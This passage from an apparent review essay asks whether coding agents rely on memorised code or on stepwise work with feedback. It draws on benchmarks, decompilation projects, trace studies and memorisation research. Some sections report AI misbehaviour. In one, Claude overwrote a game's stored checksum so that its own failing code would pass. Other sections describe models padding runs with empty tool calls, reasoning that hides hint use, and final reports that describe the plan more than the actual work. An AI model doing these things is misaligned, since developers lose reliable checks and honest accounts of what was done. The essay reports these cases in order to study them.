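More test runs did not help every agent. The researchers limited local runs to 3, 5, 15 or 30 per problem, or set no limit. As the limit rose, Opus solved more problems in both Befunge-98 and Brainfuck, while Sonnet improved only in Befunge-98. Haiku stayed near the bottom in both languages. It could make little use of the feedback, like the Llama models before they were trained with test results.

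Opus solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as many output tokens as Sonnet used, so its advantage did not come from writing more. Once it had a working library, each new problem took less effort.

### Adaptation or a return to Python?

Sharma and colleagues see these results as adaptation, in which strong agents use tools and feedback to build "a working model of the target language" during the session. The agents chose their method unprompted, tested it, and improved it from one problem to the next.

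A sceptic could answer that the agents avoided the unfamiliar language as much as they could. They did most of their work in Python, which they know very well, and the problems were textbook exercises that GPT-5.4 can solve in Python without any tools. The idea of generating Brainfuck may also come from training, because programmers have published compilers that translate other languages into it. On this reading, the study shows that agents are good at converting new problems into ones they already know how to solve.

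An earlier experiment gives this reading some support. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025) tested models on Pyth, a very compact language based on Python. Adding a few checked solutions to similar problems raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%. In the first EsoLang-Bench study, solved examples raised scores by an average of only 0.8 points. Sharma and Chopra attribute the difference to Pyth's similarity to Python, which lets a model apply what it learned about Python. But their own examples may have been flawed, so the contrast is not very reliable.

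Both readings seem partly right. A generator saves the agent from keeping track of cells, but the agent still has to write helper functions that produce correct Brainfuck, which the weaker agents couldn't do. A 24,500-character program that depends on Opus's own arrangement of cells is very unlikely to have been in its training data. The decompression view allows for an agent that translates a known program into another language, but here the agent first had to build and debug the translator.

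The cleanest test would use a new language that no model could have seen, preferably one that is hard to generate from Python. Sharma and colleagues propose constructing such a language in future work. They don't claim that the four existing languages were absent from training. Another experiment could let agents keep the shell but block generators, which would separate the effect of using generators from the effect of testing.

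### Problems newer than the model

Researchers can also exclude stored solutions by using problems that appeared after a model's training ended. LiveCodeBench, for example, collects programming contest problems and records their release dates. This method stops working for newer models whose training data extends past those dates. Version 6 covers problems from May 2023 to April 2025, and Sharma and colleagues list scores between 81.5% and 84.7% for five of their six agents. Those models came out in early 2026 and had probably trained on data from after April 2025, so their high scores are weak evidence of how they handle new problems.

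Better evidence comes from the newer tasks that Chen and colleagues used to check their disguise. On these, GPT-5.4-mini fixed 19 bugs whose original fixes were written too late to be in its training data. It had solved a larger share of SWE-bench Verified, but the newer tasks may be harder, so memory may not explain the whole difference.

*An x86-64 backend for raven-uxn* (Keeter, 2026) describes a smaller example. Raven-uxn runs programs written for Uxn, a simple virtual computer. In late 2024, Keeter invited others to write a fast version for the x86-64 processors in most PCs. Nobody did, so in early 2026 Keeter gave the job to Claude Code and deliberately didn't help with the implementation. Claude Code's first draft passed the project's unit tests and its fuzzer, which tries large numbers of random programs.

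The model could hardly have memorized the finished code, since nobody had written it before. But its parts were more familiar, because Uxn has public documentation and x86-64 is one of the most widely used instruction sets. The task was largely to translate each Uxn instruction into x86-64 code. Keeter says starting from an empty file would have gone much worse without the agent.

### Recovering the source code of a 1999 game

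Decompilation turns a program's machine code back into source code. Chris Lewis has used coding agents to decompile Snowboard Kids 2, a Nintendo 64 game whose source code was never public. Lewis explains in *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games* that the developers wrote the game in C and probably compiled it with GCC 2.7.2.

The project uses matching decompilation, which has an unusually strict test. An agent reads the machine code of one function, works out what it does and writes a version in C. It then compiles that version with the same compiler and settings as the original. The result must be identical to the original machine code, including instruction order and processor registers, so C code that only does the same thing will usually fail.

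In *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, Lewis describes a script that ran for hours without supervision. It picked the function that looked easiest and started a Claude session, usually with Opus 4.5, to decompile it. Claude had instructions to give up after about ten attempts without progress. According to a chart that Willison (2025) describes, the share of matched code had taken more than two months to rise from 20% to 25%, and then rose to 45% in about two weeks.

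Most of the game had no public source code at that point, so Claude could not have recalled it. The style of its answers also suggests that it was working from the machine code. Many answers matched the machine code exactly but contained clumsy pointer arithmetic, `goto` statements and odd temporary variables. The game's developers probably wrote simpler code in 1999, and code recalled from training should have the same style as theirs.

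However, the agent had far more information than one writing a program from a short description. The machine code specifies everything the function does, so the task is closer to translation than to design. Some functions may also resemble public code from other games, since Nintendo supplied developers with shared libraries. The project shows that an agent with a complete description of the behaviour and an exact test can write C code that nobody had published.

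Progress on the decompilation project slowed at 58%, and Lewis then had the script look for functions similar to ones already matched. The agent could use the finished C code as an example, which helped raise the total to about 75%. In *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation*, Lewis reports that 85% of successful functions took 28 attempts or fewer, but one took 87. The example code came from the project's own files, and the corrections came from comparing compiled code, so the model's weights supplied only part of each solution.

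Lewis also tried a permuter, a program that makes millions of small random changes to code that almost matches. It sometimes found a match, but it often added strange code that improved the score without getting closer to the original. Claude treated these changes as clues and wasted effort on them, so Lewis eventually removed the tool. Random changes checked by an automatic test were therefore not enough to finish the work, even when a function was already more than 95% matched.

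Claude tended to give up immediately on functions of more than 1,000 instructions, and had trouble with graphics and mathematics. For months, neither Claude nor Lewis could match one function that has only 86 instructions and computes an inverse square root. Programmers have published many ways to do this, but knowing the method doesn't reveal the exact C code that an old compiler turned into those instructions.

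An exact test is good evidence only if the agent can't edit it. Once, when Claude couldn't match a function, it replaced the stored checksum of the original game with one for its own version. Lewis had to discard all the work done after that and then blocked changes to the checksum.

The game is now fully decompiled. Lewis says agents greatly sped up the work, but considers the community of human decompilers more important, and thanks several of them for work on the last ten functions. A second project, gambiconf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero*, used Claude Code to match 51% of Klonoa: Empire of Dreams, a 2001 Game Boy Advance game. This makes it less likely that Lewis's results depended on something specific to one game.

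### Proofs of open conjectures

Mathematical proofs can rule out a stored solution even more firmly, because we can be nearly certain that nobody had already solved a famous open problem. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, says that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, which would tell mathematicians a lot about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude.

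The proof is also a very large piece of software, with about 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which mathematicians write theorems and proofs as code. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects a proof with a gap, just as a compiler rejects a program with a type error. Lean can check each small result, or lemma, separately, so an agent can keep the lemmas that pass and work on the rest. The program of 20 separately testable parts offered the same advantage, but Lean's check is much more reliable than that program's tests.

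A proof that passes Lean's checks could still prove the wrong statement or rely on a hidden assumption. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the Lean and Mathlib communities ruled out both problems within a day. Experts had already checked the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

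Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports another full check of 175,187 files. The theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A shortened version of about 76,000 lines appeared five days after the original and also passed. It is less than 0.5% as long, so the proof required far less information than the original's line count suggests.

Claude could not have recalled this proof from training, because no one had found it yet, but it could have learned much of the mathematics behind it. The proof uses published results, which are listed in a guide Rubinstein has been writing, but it combines them in a new way. The recombination view predicts this for a task with familiar parts and a reliable check, though "recombination" may understate the achievement of finding a proof that mathematicians had sought for 167 years.

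Selection among attempts can't explain the result either, since picking the only success from a million complete attempts would have added just 20 bits.

It is harder to tell how much Claude did alone, because Alpöge is an expert and took part in the work. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that the release consisted of a four-page note and the Lean code, without a conventional paper. The code establishes that the theorem is true, but it doesn't show which ideas came from Alpöge and which from Claude, or how many approaches failed first.

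An earlier result gives a somewhat better view of Claude's own work. In August 2026, Claude found a new result about the same function while attempting a task for Anthropic. It had subagents review the proofs, look for counterexamples and prove the result again from scratch. It also downloaded 54 research papers to check that nobody had already published the result. Two Anthropic mathematicians then examined the work. The literature search matters here because an AI system could easily mistake a half-remembered theorem for its own discovery.

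## What development logs and commit histories can show

The argument over emulators and compilers relies heavily on development logs, because antirez based the step-by-step view largely on watching an agent build a program gradually. That observation supports the view only to the extent that an agent relying on recall would have left a different log.

### What a trace records

A commit history contains less information than an agent's trace. Each commit is a saved version of the project with a short message, so the history leaves out command output and anything the agent tried and undid between commits. Users and agents can also merge or reorder commits. A neat series of commits may come from a messy process, or from an agent that wrote the whole program at once and then committed it file by file.

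Neither record contains the computation that produced each action. The model calculates a probability for every possible token, but the harness normally saves only the selected token. If an agent opens a manual to the page on a processor instruction and then writes correct code for that instruction, the trace looks the same whether the model needed the page or could have written the same code without it.

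A trace shows the order of events and what the agent had access to, so it can reveal that an agent copied an answer from its surroundings. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) found in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* that the public test environments for SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, included the projects' later git history. This leak raised some models' scores by up to 6.9%. Someone who saw only the final patch might credit it to skill or memorisation, but the commands in the trace would show that the agent had looked up the fix.

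### Why recalled code can also arrive in stages

An agent reciting a program from memory could still produce a commit history in which the program grows piece by piece, if the program is too long for one reply. Claude's C compiler has roughly a million tokens, so with a limit of 32,000 tokens per reply, an agent that had memorized all of it would need at least 32 replies to write it out, and its context might fill up along the way. The reply limit doesn't explain the gradual growth of antirez's Z80 emulator, which at about 12,000 tokens would have fitted into one reply.

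A log can also look gradual because the agent was told to work in many steps. antirez's rules required frequent commits and tests, and harnesses often contain similar instructions. Gupta and colleagues told Claude models to "make 50+ tool calls" because this got them to check facts instead of reasoning at length from assumptions. Gemini and Grok models given the same instruction often sent empty tool calls until they reached the number, so a log may contain many steps that did nothing.

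Even the effort setting changes a coding agent's log. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) ran the same Claude Opus 4.8 weights in Claude Code on 110 tasks at four effort settings.

| Effort setting | Average actions per run | Share of actions that changed a file |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 31.3 | 19.9% |
| Medium | 35.5 | 18.0% |
| High | 39.8 | 17.1% |
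| Extra high | 54.4 | 15.4% |

Most of the extra actions went into exploring and reading. At the highest setting, the agent also reviewed its changes after the last edit in 67% of runs, compared with 13% at the lowest. Someone comparing a log from each setting might think that one agent worked methodically and the other wrote from memory, even though only the setting differed.

Imperfect recall would add bugs and repairs to the log as well.

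Finally, models learn from records of gradual work, so an agent can have a trained habit of editing and testing in steps whether or not its code comes from a stored program. Public repositories contain the commit histories of programs that people built gradually, and developers now also train models on recorded agent runs. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) describes collecting such runs from a capable agent in real development environments, so that the training data shows how edits change test results and how errors lead to revisions. *When Requirements Interact* (2026) measured how often two models revised and retested their code after a failed test. Further training on coding tasks raised the rate from 77.1% to 86.0% for one model and from 77.7% to 87.1% for the other.

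### How much a gradual log proves

Suppose someone considers the step-by-step view and recall equally likely before reading a log. Suppose also that an agent working step by step would leave a gradual log 95% of the time, and that an agent relying on recall would do so 80% of the time, for the reasons above. These percentages are only illustrative. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the step-by-step view after seeing a gradual log is

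0.95 × 0.5 / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.54

Starting from even odds, the log raises the probability only to 54%. Each further log would multiply the odds by about 1.19, so it would take about 17 independent logs to reach 95%. But logs from similar agents aren't independent. If an instruction to commit often made one log gradual, the same instruction probably made the others gradual too.

On the same assumptions, a program that appears all at once is stronger evidence. This would happen 5% of the time if agents work step by step and 20% of the time if they recall the program, so one such log would raise the probability of recall from 50% to 80%. The first major commit of Claude's C compiler, which laid down the basic architecture, is therefore more informative than the gradual work that followed. But an agent might also write a program all at once because it had planned it at length beforehand.

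### Details that favour one explanation

To shift the odds much further, a log must contain something that is likely under one explanation and very unlikely under the other.

A log can suggest recall if the agent uses a correct constant that appears in nothing it read. Suppose an agent writing a ZX Spectrum emulator sets the length of a screen frame to 69,888 clock cycles, although no document or tool output contained that number. The agent is unlikely to have guessed it, so it probably came from the weights, unless the agent could have calculated it. For example, if the documentation says that a frame has 312 lines of 224 cycles each, the agent could have multiplied them to get 69,888.

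Even if the agent did remember the number, it may have learned it from any of the many articles about the Spectrum. One programmer's arbitrary choice, such as an unexplained buffer size of 3,017 bytes, would point much more clearly to one program. GPT-5.2's memory of when Django added the `edit_only` parameter falls in between, because it identifies the project but could have come from the release notes as easily as from the code.

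A fix that depends on an unpredictable output is evidence that the agent is working step by step. Suppose a game's data file begins with a header whose length is equally likely to be any whole number of bytes from 0 to 255. The agent prints the start of the file, sees that the header is 37 bytes long and writes code that skips 37 bytes. An agent that ignored the output would choose 37 once in 256 attempts on average. If an agent that used the output would write 37 in 90% of cases, and both explanations were equally likely at the start, the probability that the agent used the output rises to 99.6%. The evidence is even clearer if the agent first assumed 32 bytes, because the log then shows what it expected before it saw the output.

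This calculation fails if the file format is public, since the model could have learned the header length in training. It also applies only to that one line of code, and the rest of the program could still have come from memory. A reader would need to find many such details across the program to conclude that feedback had shaped most of it.

Print statements are a good place to look for signs that an agent is working step by step. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* distinguishes between assertions, which check a result against an expected value, and prints, which reveal a value. A passing assertion only confirms what the agent expected, but the agent can learn something from a printed value that it couldn't have known beforehand. The log then shows whether its next edit used that value.

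### What large collections of logs show

Badertdinov and Golubev sorted the actions in 143,209 agent runs into categories such as searching, reading, editing and testing. The runs came from 125 combinations of model, harness and settings, all working on tasks from real software projects. The researchers then picked 60 pairs of agents that used the same harness and had success rates within one percentage point of each other.

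In 58 of the 60 pairs, the two agents clearly differed on at least three of six measures, such as the number of actions and the share of them spent exploring. When the researchers compared runs by the same agent as a control, they found differences this large less than 1% of the time. Agents can therefore be equally successful while working quite differently, so a description of how one agent works may not fit another.

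A simple comparison of the mix of actions each agent took could pick out the right agent from 111 agents 85% of the time, even on different projects. Some of what looks like a response to a particular bug may therefore be the agent's usual routine. However, the agents hadn't all worked on the same mix of tasks, which may have made them easier to tell apart. Badertdinov and Golubev also caution that their results describe observable actions, not internal reasoning.

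Gupta and colleagues studied about 154,000 runs by 38 models. For bug-fixing tasks, they tracked how much of a known correct patch the agent's code contained as the run progressed. On SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the whole patch in a single edit in 77% of its runs, and Opus 4.6 did so in 70%, even though Gemini's average progress looked smooth and almost steady.

The average looks gradual because the edits come at different times. If ten runs each jump from no fix to a complete one, the first a tenth of the way through, the second two tenths and so on, their average rises in ten equal steps even though no single run did. A chart of average progress therefore can't show that individual agents work gradually.

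A single edit isn't strong evidence of recall, because many fixes in SWE-bench Verified are only a line or two long, and an agent may spend most of a run reading the code before changing it. Some runs did build a fix in stages. In one Django task, Opus 4.6 made three separate changes, each adding another part of a correct fix.

A longer log does not mean more careful work. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compared successful and failed runs by three agents and found that long, variable runs often ended in failure. Hard tasks probably explain much of this, since they lead to both longer runs and more failures.

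Researchers generally have to intervene in an agent's run to learn whether a step recorded in the log, such as running tests, made a difference. Lin and colleagues counted an average of 8.8 test runs per task in 7,745 public traces, with averages for different agents ranging from about 2 to 19. But when they stopped agents from running the projects' code, success rates barely changed.

### Changing what the agent reads

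Researchers can test whether an agent uses a tool's output by altering that output and seeing what the agent does next. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compares how agents do with accurate output, misleading output and no useful output. If an agent does better with accurate output than with none, the output helped. If it does worse with misleading output than with none, it was relying on what it read. An agent that behaves the same way in all three conditions probably didn't need the output.

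Gumaan applied the method to single steps. After a small model's action failed, the context contained either the real error message, a false report of success, or a neutral reply with no information about the result, while everything else stayed the same. When the task was to repair a program, models were slightly less likely to repeat the faulty code after the real error message than after the neutral reply. So the error message had some effect even on models that tended to copy their own failed code, which a log of their repeated mistakes would not have shown.

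He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, tried to find the decisive steps in runs by a full coding agent. They used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, but the agent only had to find the files that needed changing. The effect of a step is how much the expected result would change if the agent had done something else at that point, with everything before it the same. To estimate this, the researchers restored runs to 190 points across 38 tasks and let the agent continue several times from each. The effects of single steps were too small to locate within their budget.

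Predictions of which file an agent would open next were more successful. When the agent opened a file for the first time, a ranking based only on the latest tool output placed that file in its top three 33% of the time. A ranking based on how the project's files depend on one another did so 6% of the time. This suggests that the agent chose files based on what it had just read, as the step-by-step view predicts.

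About 69% of newly opened files had already appeared in tool output. The agent must have got the names of the other 31% somewhere else. It might have read them in the bug report, guessed them from the project's naming conventions, or remembered them from training. He and colleagues didn't separate these possibilities, but memory is plausible, since OpenAI's o3 could often name the right file in SWE-bench Verified without seeing the project.

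The study also found that language models acting as judges blamed different steps for a failure when they could see what happened afterwards. People who read an emulator's log already knowing that the emulator worked may make a similar mistake, giving too much credit to steps that look important in hindsight.

### Whether written reasoning shows what drove a decision

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this explanation of each step is also model output and may leave out what actually determined the choice. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a reasoning trace faithful if it reflects the information the model relied on, and argues that researchers should test for faithfulness rather than assume it. A faithful trace can still contain mistakes, because the model may have relied on a false belief.

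In a common test, researchers add a hint to the question, such as a suggestion that a particular answer is correct. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and researchers check whether the hint appears in its reasoning. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used such tests in 2025 and found that reasoning models disclosed their use of a hint less than 20% of the time.

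Other experiments, described in *Lie to Me* (2026), changed the reasoning itself by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or rewording it. If the answer stays the same after such a change, the model probably didn't depend on the original reasoning. The paper also cites a study in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than other models, though that study used only one kind of hint.

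*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises research that found reasoning tends to be faithful when a problem is too hard for the model to solve without it. Once a model has settled on an answer, it may keep writing reasoning that no longer affects the result. By this logic, an agent's notes on a bug it can't solve in one step are more trustworthy than its explanation of a routine function. None of these papers tested hints or altered reasoning during a long coding task, so this is an extrapolation.

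An agent's reasoning not mentioning that it remembers a program is therefore only weak evidence against recall. Suppose models that rely on a memory mention it 20% of the time and other models never do. The absence of a mention would then lower the probability of recall from 50% to 44%. The 20% may be too high, because it comes from hints the model had just read, and a model may be unable to tell that a line of code came from a particular training document. An explicit mention is much stronger evidence, as it was with `edit_only`.

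Development logs often contain hardly any of the agent's reasoning. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. Only 11.5% of the sessions contained any of the model's separate reasoning. The median passage was 40 characters long, so these passages were probably summaries.

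The agents' closing reports left out even more. On average, a report referred to about one in eleven of the agent's actions, and a model that read only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. Some omission is reasonable, since few users want to hear about every file an agent opened. The method also matched each claim to at most one action, so a sentence about running the tests several times counted as one action. More worryingly, the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done. An agent's claim that it built a program in careful stages is therefore worth checking against the commands it ran.

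Using another language model to check the reports' claims is risky. In a sample of 99 claims, a model labeled 66 as supported by the log, but a human reader rejected 37 of those. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore drew no conclusions from the model's labels about whether claims were true.

### Tracing code to training documents

Another approach, training-data attribution, estimates how much each training document contributed to a particular output. In principle, researchers could remove a document, retrain the model and measure how the probability of that output changes. Doing this for millions of documents would take far too much computation, so they use approximations.

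In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Laura Ruis and colleagues estimated which training documents most influenced how language models answered factual questions and simple mathematical ones. They studied models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and searched a sample of 2.5 billion training tokens. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions depended on different documents. For mathematical questions, the most influential documents usually didn't contain the answer. They often demonstrated a method with formulas or code, and the same documents tended to influence many questions of the same type.

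These results fit the recombination view well, because the models seemed to draw on general methods rather than stored answers. But the problems were far simpler than writing an emulator. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) likewise reports that memorisation affects factual questions most, and that this effect grows with model size. Writing an emulator requires both general methods and hundreds of facts about a processor.

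Newer methods work in the opposite direction, starting from a text the model has written. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, adjust the weights slightly to make that text more likely, then less likely, and measure how these changes affect the model's ability to predict each training document. The documents whose predictions change most are the most likely sources. The method outperformed earlier ones in their tests, but they still describe finding the most influential training data as an open problem.

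Nobody seems to have applied attribution to a complete run by a coding agent. Outsiders can't do it for Claude or GPT because they have neither the weights nor the training data. Even a company with both would have to trace thousands of tokens, each of which also depends on the documents and test results in the context. A smaller experiment might be feasible with an open model and a single function, such as the one that sets the Z80's flags. The decompression view would gain support if one public emulator had far more influence than any other document, while recombination would be more likely if the influence came from many manuals, articles and emulators.

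### Separating memory from general ability inside a network

If researchers could remove a model's memorised text and leave its other abilities intact, they could ask it to write the emulator again and see what it still managed. Some results suggest that part of this is possible. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes recitation of often-repeated text from recollection of rare text in Pythia, a family of open models. It reports that memorisation could be removed from the finished model by changing a small set of highly influential parameters.

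Other studies suggest that a clean separation would be difficult. According to *Guess or Recall?* (2025), a model doesn't store a memorised paragraph in one place. Parts of the opening trigger parts of the continuation, and the model fills the gaps with its general knowledge of language. The two findings may be compatible, because a few parameters can be necessary for reciting a passage without containing all of it.

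*Reason to Rote* (2025) found that the parts of a network involved in memorising answers included the parts that solved similar problems by general rules. This suggests that memorisation builds on general ability. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) therefore proposes training models from the start to keep memorised sequences in separate components. With an earlier method of this kind, removing those components still made the model worse overall. Removing them could also impair a model's general ability to write an emulator, so a failure afterwards wouldn't prove that the model had been reciting one. These studies used memorised text and short reasoning problems, and nobody appears to have tried the experiment with an emulator.

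In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded the internal states of two open models during 22,714 runs on long coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. They then trained simple classifiers called probes to predict from these states whether the current version of the code would pass its tests.

Accuracy was the chance that a probe would score a randomly chosen passing version of the code higher than a failing one, so guessing would give 50%. The best probes reached 83%. They could also predict, better than chance, whether the code would pass up to about 25 steps later. For one model, accuracy on SWE-Bench Pro fell from about 82% for the current code to 65% for the code 25 steps later.

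Silva and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models anticipate programs they have not yet written. But the median run had 52 steps and only two edits, so the code was often the same 25 steps later. A probe could also do fairly well by detecting how hard a task was. When the researchers retrained the probe with shuffled labels, its accuracy fell to 50%. This shows that the internal states contain real information, but it doesn't rule out either of these other explanations.

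They also caution that a probe may find information that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model uses it, they suggest changing the internal state in the direction the probe identified and measuring how the next edit changes. Even if the models do look ahead, an agent that recalled a patch from training might also show internal signs that the patch would succeed before writing it. Comparing the probes' results on bugs fixed before and after the model's training ended would help separate planning from recall, provided the two groups were equally difficult.

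## What human programmers recall and learn, and what agents retain

The step-by-step view compares agents with human programmers, so evidence that agents rely on recall counts against it only if programmers rely on recall much less than agents do. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied what programmers remember, mostly using short programs and small groups of people.

### How experts remember code

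McKeithen, Reitman and colleagues (1981), in *Knowledge Organization and Skill Differences in Computer Programmers*, showed a 31-line program to 53 people, including beginners, students who had just finished a first course, and six experts who taught the language. Half of each group saw the program in its normal order, and the other half saw the same lines shuffled. Everyone studied the program for two minutes and then wrote down as much as they could remember, five times in total.

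Experts remembered much more of the normal program than beginners did. The results for the last attempt add up to about 18 lines for the average expert and 7 for the average beginner. With the shuffled program, the two groups didn't differ significantly, so the experts' advantage came from recognising familiar groups of lines, which psychologists call chunks, and remembering each group as a unit, not just from better memory in general. For example, all the experts who saw the normal program recalled the line that starts a loop for reading in a table of numbers, and none of the beginners did.

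Only three experts saw each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference on the shuffled program. However, Détienne's *Expert Programming Knowledge* cites a 1976 study with the same pattern.

In a second experiment, McKeithen and colleagues had people memorise 21 words that have a fixed meaning in the programming language, and inferred from the order of recall which words each person grouped together. One beginner seems to have made up a story with phrases such as "true is real then false". The experts grouped the words by how they are used in programs, and their groupings were very similar. If programmers organise their knowledge in similar ways, they may well write similar code without copying one another.

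### When familiar patterns mislead

In *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984), Soloway and Ehrlich proposed that expert programmers know standard code fragments, called programming plans, and conventions for using them. An example of a plan is a counter that starts at zero and goes up by one each time a loop repeats, and an example of a convention is naming a variable after what it does.

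According to Détienne, they tested this by removing one line from a program and asking people to fill it in, without saying what the program was for. Some versions followed the conventions and others broke them, for instance by storing the smallest number found so far in a variable called `max`. Experts did better than novices overall, but unconventional programs lowered their scores more than novices' scores. Experts also tended to fill in the conventional line even where it was wrong.

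Experience can mislead programmers in less contrived code too. Hansen, Goldstone and Lumsdaine (2013), in *What Makes Code Hard to Understand?*, asked 162 people who knew some Python to predict the output of ten short programs. Experience usually helped. But one program filtered two lists and then found the numbers common to the original lists, and 22% of participants answered as if it had used the filtered lists. People with more Python experience were more likely to make this mistake, probably because real programs usually use what they have just computed.

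Language models make similar mistakes. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) describes tests in which familiar operators had new meanings, as if a plus sign now meant subtraction. Models often lost 40 to 70 percentage points of accuracy even though they were given the new rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro was still at least 98% accurate on programs written by people, so not all models have this weakness.

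Programmers also predict code as they read it. Détienne had experienced programmers read a Pascal program one instruction at a time and say what they expected elsewhere in it. When they saw a variable set to 1, they inferred it was a counter and a later line would add 1 to it. Language models make much the same kind of prediction, though not necessarily by the same mechanism. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) reports a moderate correlation (0.47) between how improbable confusing code was according to a model and how strongly programmers' brains responded to it. The correlation was negligible for clear code.

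### Planning and debugging

Programmers need more than knowledge of plans. *An Exploratory Study of Writing and Revising Explicit Programming Strategies* (2020) cites research in which a good strategy for a task could affect success more than knowing plans and design patterns. McKeithen and colleagues mention earlier studies in which more skilled programmers got a program working sooner but were no faster at debugging or modifying a new one.

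Programmers also rely on memory when they debug. Freeman's *The Organization and Character of Programmers' Knowledge Concerning Software Bugs* compared how six professional programmers, ten students and nine people with no programming experience recalled bugs. The professionals recalled them in larger groups, much as experts recall code. A programmer may suspect that a loop runs once too often because they have seen that bug many times, and then print a value to check. Such a fix depends on both recall and feedback, as many of the agents' fixes do.

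Programmers also do worse when code looks unfamiliar. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) had people predict the output of functions with changed names or rearranged logic. These changes generally slowed people down and tended to make them less accurate. Experience in one programming language helped only to a limited extent in another. Agents had similar trouble when researchers disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified.

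Agents therefore differ from programmers in how much they can recall and how exactly, rather than in whether they rely heavily on recall. After ten minutes of study, the experts in the 1981 experiment failed to recall about 13 of the 31 lines, while some language models can recite most of a novel. Few programmers could write out someone else's emulator from memory, so an agent that relied on that kind of recall would be working differently from most programmers.

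### After the task ends

Programmers usually learn from finishing a task. A beginner working out how to add up a list of numbers may start with the line that does the adding and then realise that the total must begin at zero. Next time, they can remember the whole pattern. Someone who has built a Z80 emulator should build a second one faster, even without looking at the first.

A coding agent's weights stay fixed while it works, so it can benefit from that work later only if something outside the model keeps a record or the developers retrain the model. The table shows the main substitutes for a programmer's memory.

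| Substitute | What it keeps | How it affects later work |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | Facts, decisions and advice | The harness or the agent puts them in the context |
| Helper code | Working functions and scripts | The agent has to find and call them |
| Stored past attempts | Full records of earlier work, or summaries | A search selects relevant ones for the context |
| Retraining | Changes to the weights | The new model carries them into every task |

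*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as having three parts that experience can change: its stored resources, such as notes and tools; its architecture, which includes the harness; and its weights. Fixing a bug changes the program the agent is working on but none of these parts. If the agent also saves a note about the bug, it changes its stored resources. Changes to the weights can affect more decisions than a note can, but they are harder to trace and undo.

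### Does stored experience help?

Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026), in *REM*, tested whether records of past attempts help an agent fix new bugs. They used 99 tasks and 300 successful attempts supplied with the benchmark. A language model summarized the transcript of each attempt, typically 55,000 to 170,000 tokens long, in about 270 tokens. Each summary covered where the bug was, what caused it, how to fix it and how to check the fix. The agent received the summary that seemed most relevant to its task. If one of its checks failed, it also saw the edits from that earlier attempt, but only once.

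Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 24.9% of the tasks without this memory and 27.6% with it, averaged over three runs of each. The difference is within noise. Of the 297 paired attempts, 20 succeeded only with memory and 12 only without it, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time if memory had no effect. The agent with memory solved more tasks in all three pairs of runs, but in one pair it solved only one more.

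The savings are better supported. With memory, the average cost per task fell by 17% and the average time fell from 11.9 to 8.8 minutes. Cost depended heavily on how the experience was stored. When the agent received the full transcript of the related attempt, its cost rose by 70%, and it solved 24 tasks, compared with 23 in the corresponding run without memory.

The two strongest of the five models tested did worse with memory. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 47.5% to 39.4%, a difference of eight tasks. Notes might distract a model that would have found the bug anyway. But each model had only one run per condition, and Chen and colleagues compared every form of memory with the same no-memory run. If that run was lucky, it could make every form look harmful.

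Renor (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, tested reminders within a task. When the harness shortened a small model's full context, it added back the latest finding from a subagent that explored the project. The model solved 47 of 98 tasks with these reminders and 48 without them. Reminders seemed to help on the first 48 tasks (29 solved with them, 25 without) but seemed to hurt on the next 50 (18 with, 23 without).

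All of these differences are within noise. When Renor ran 48 tasks twice without reminders, the result changed for nine of them (19%). The combined comparison is compatible with effects ranging from a loss of about 8 percentage points to a gain of about 6, so reminders could still have a small effect. The harness also asked the model to take notes, but the model did so in only 6 of 48 runs. Renor cites another benchmark, VibeMemBench, in which 11 of 12 combinations of model and memory system did no better than the model without memory.

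### Lessons from other kinds of task

Programmers can apply what they learn on one kind of job to another. *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do the same, using six benchmarks that ranged from contest problems to machine-learning research. For each benchmark, the agent received memories only from the other five. The memories took four forms: records of commands and their output, reusable sequences of actions, summaries, and general advice.

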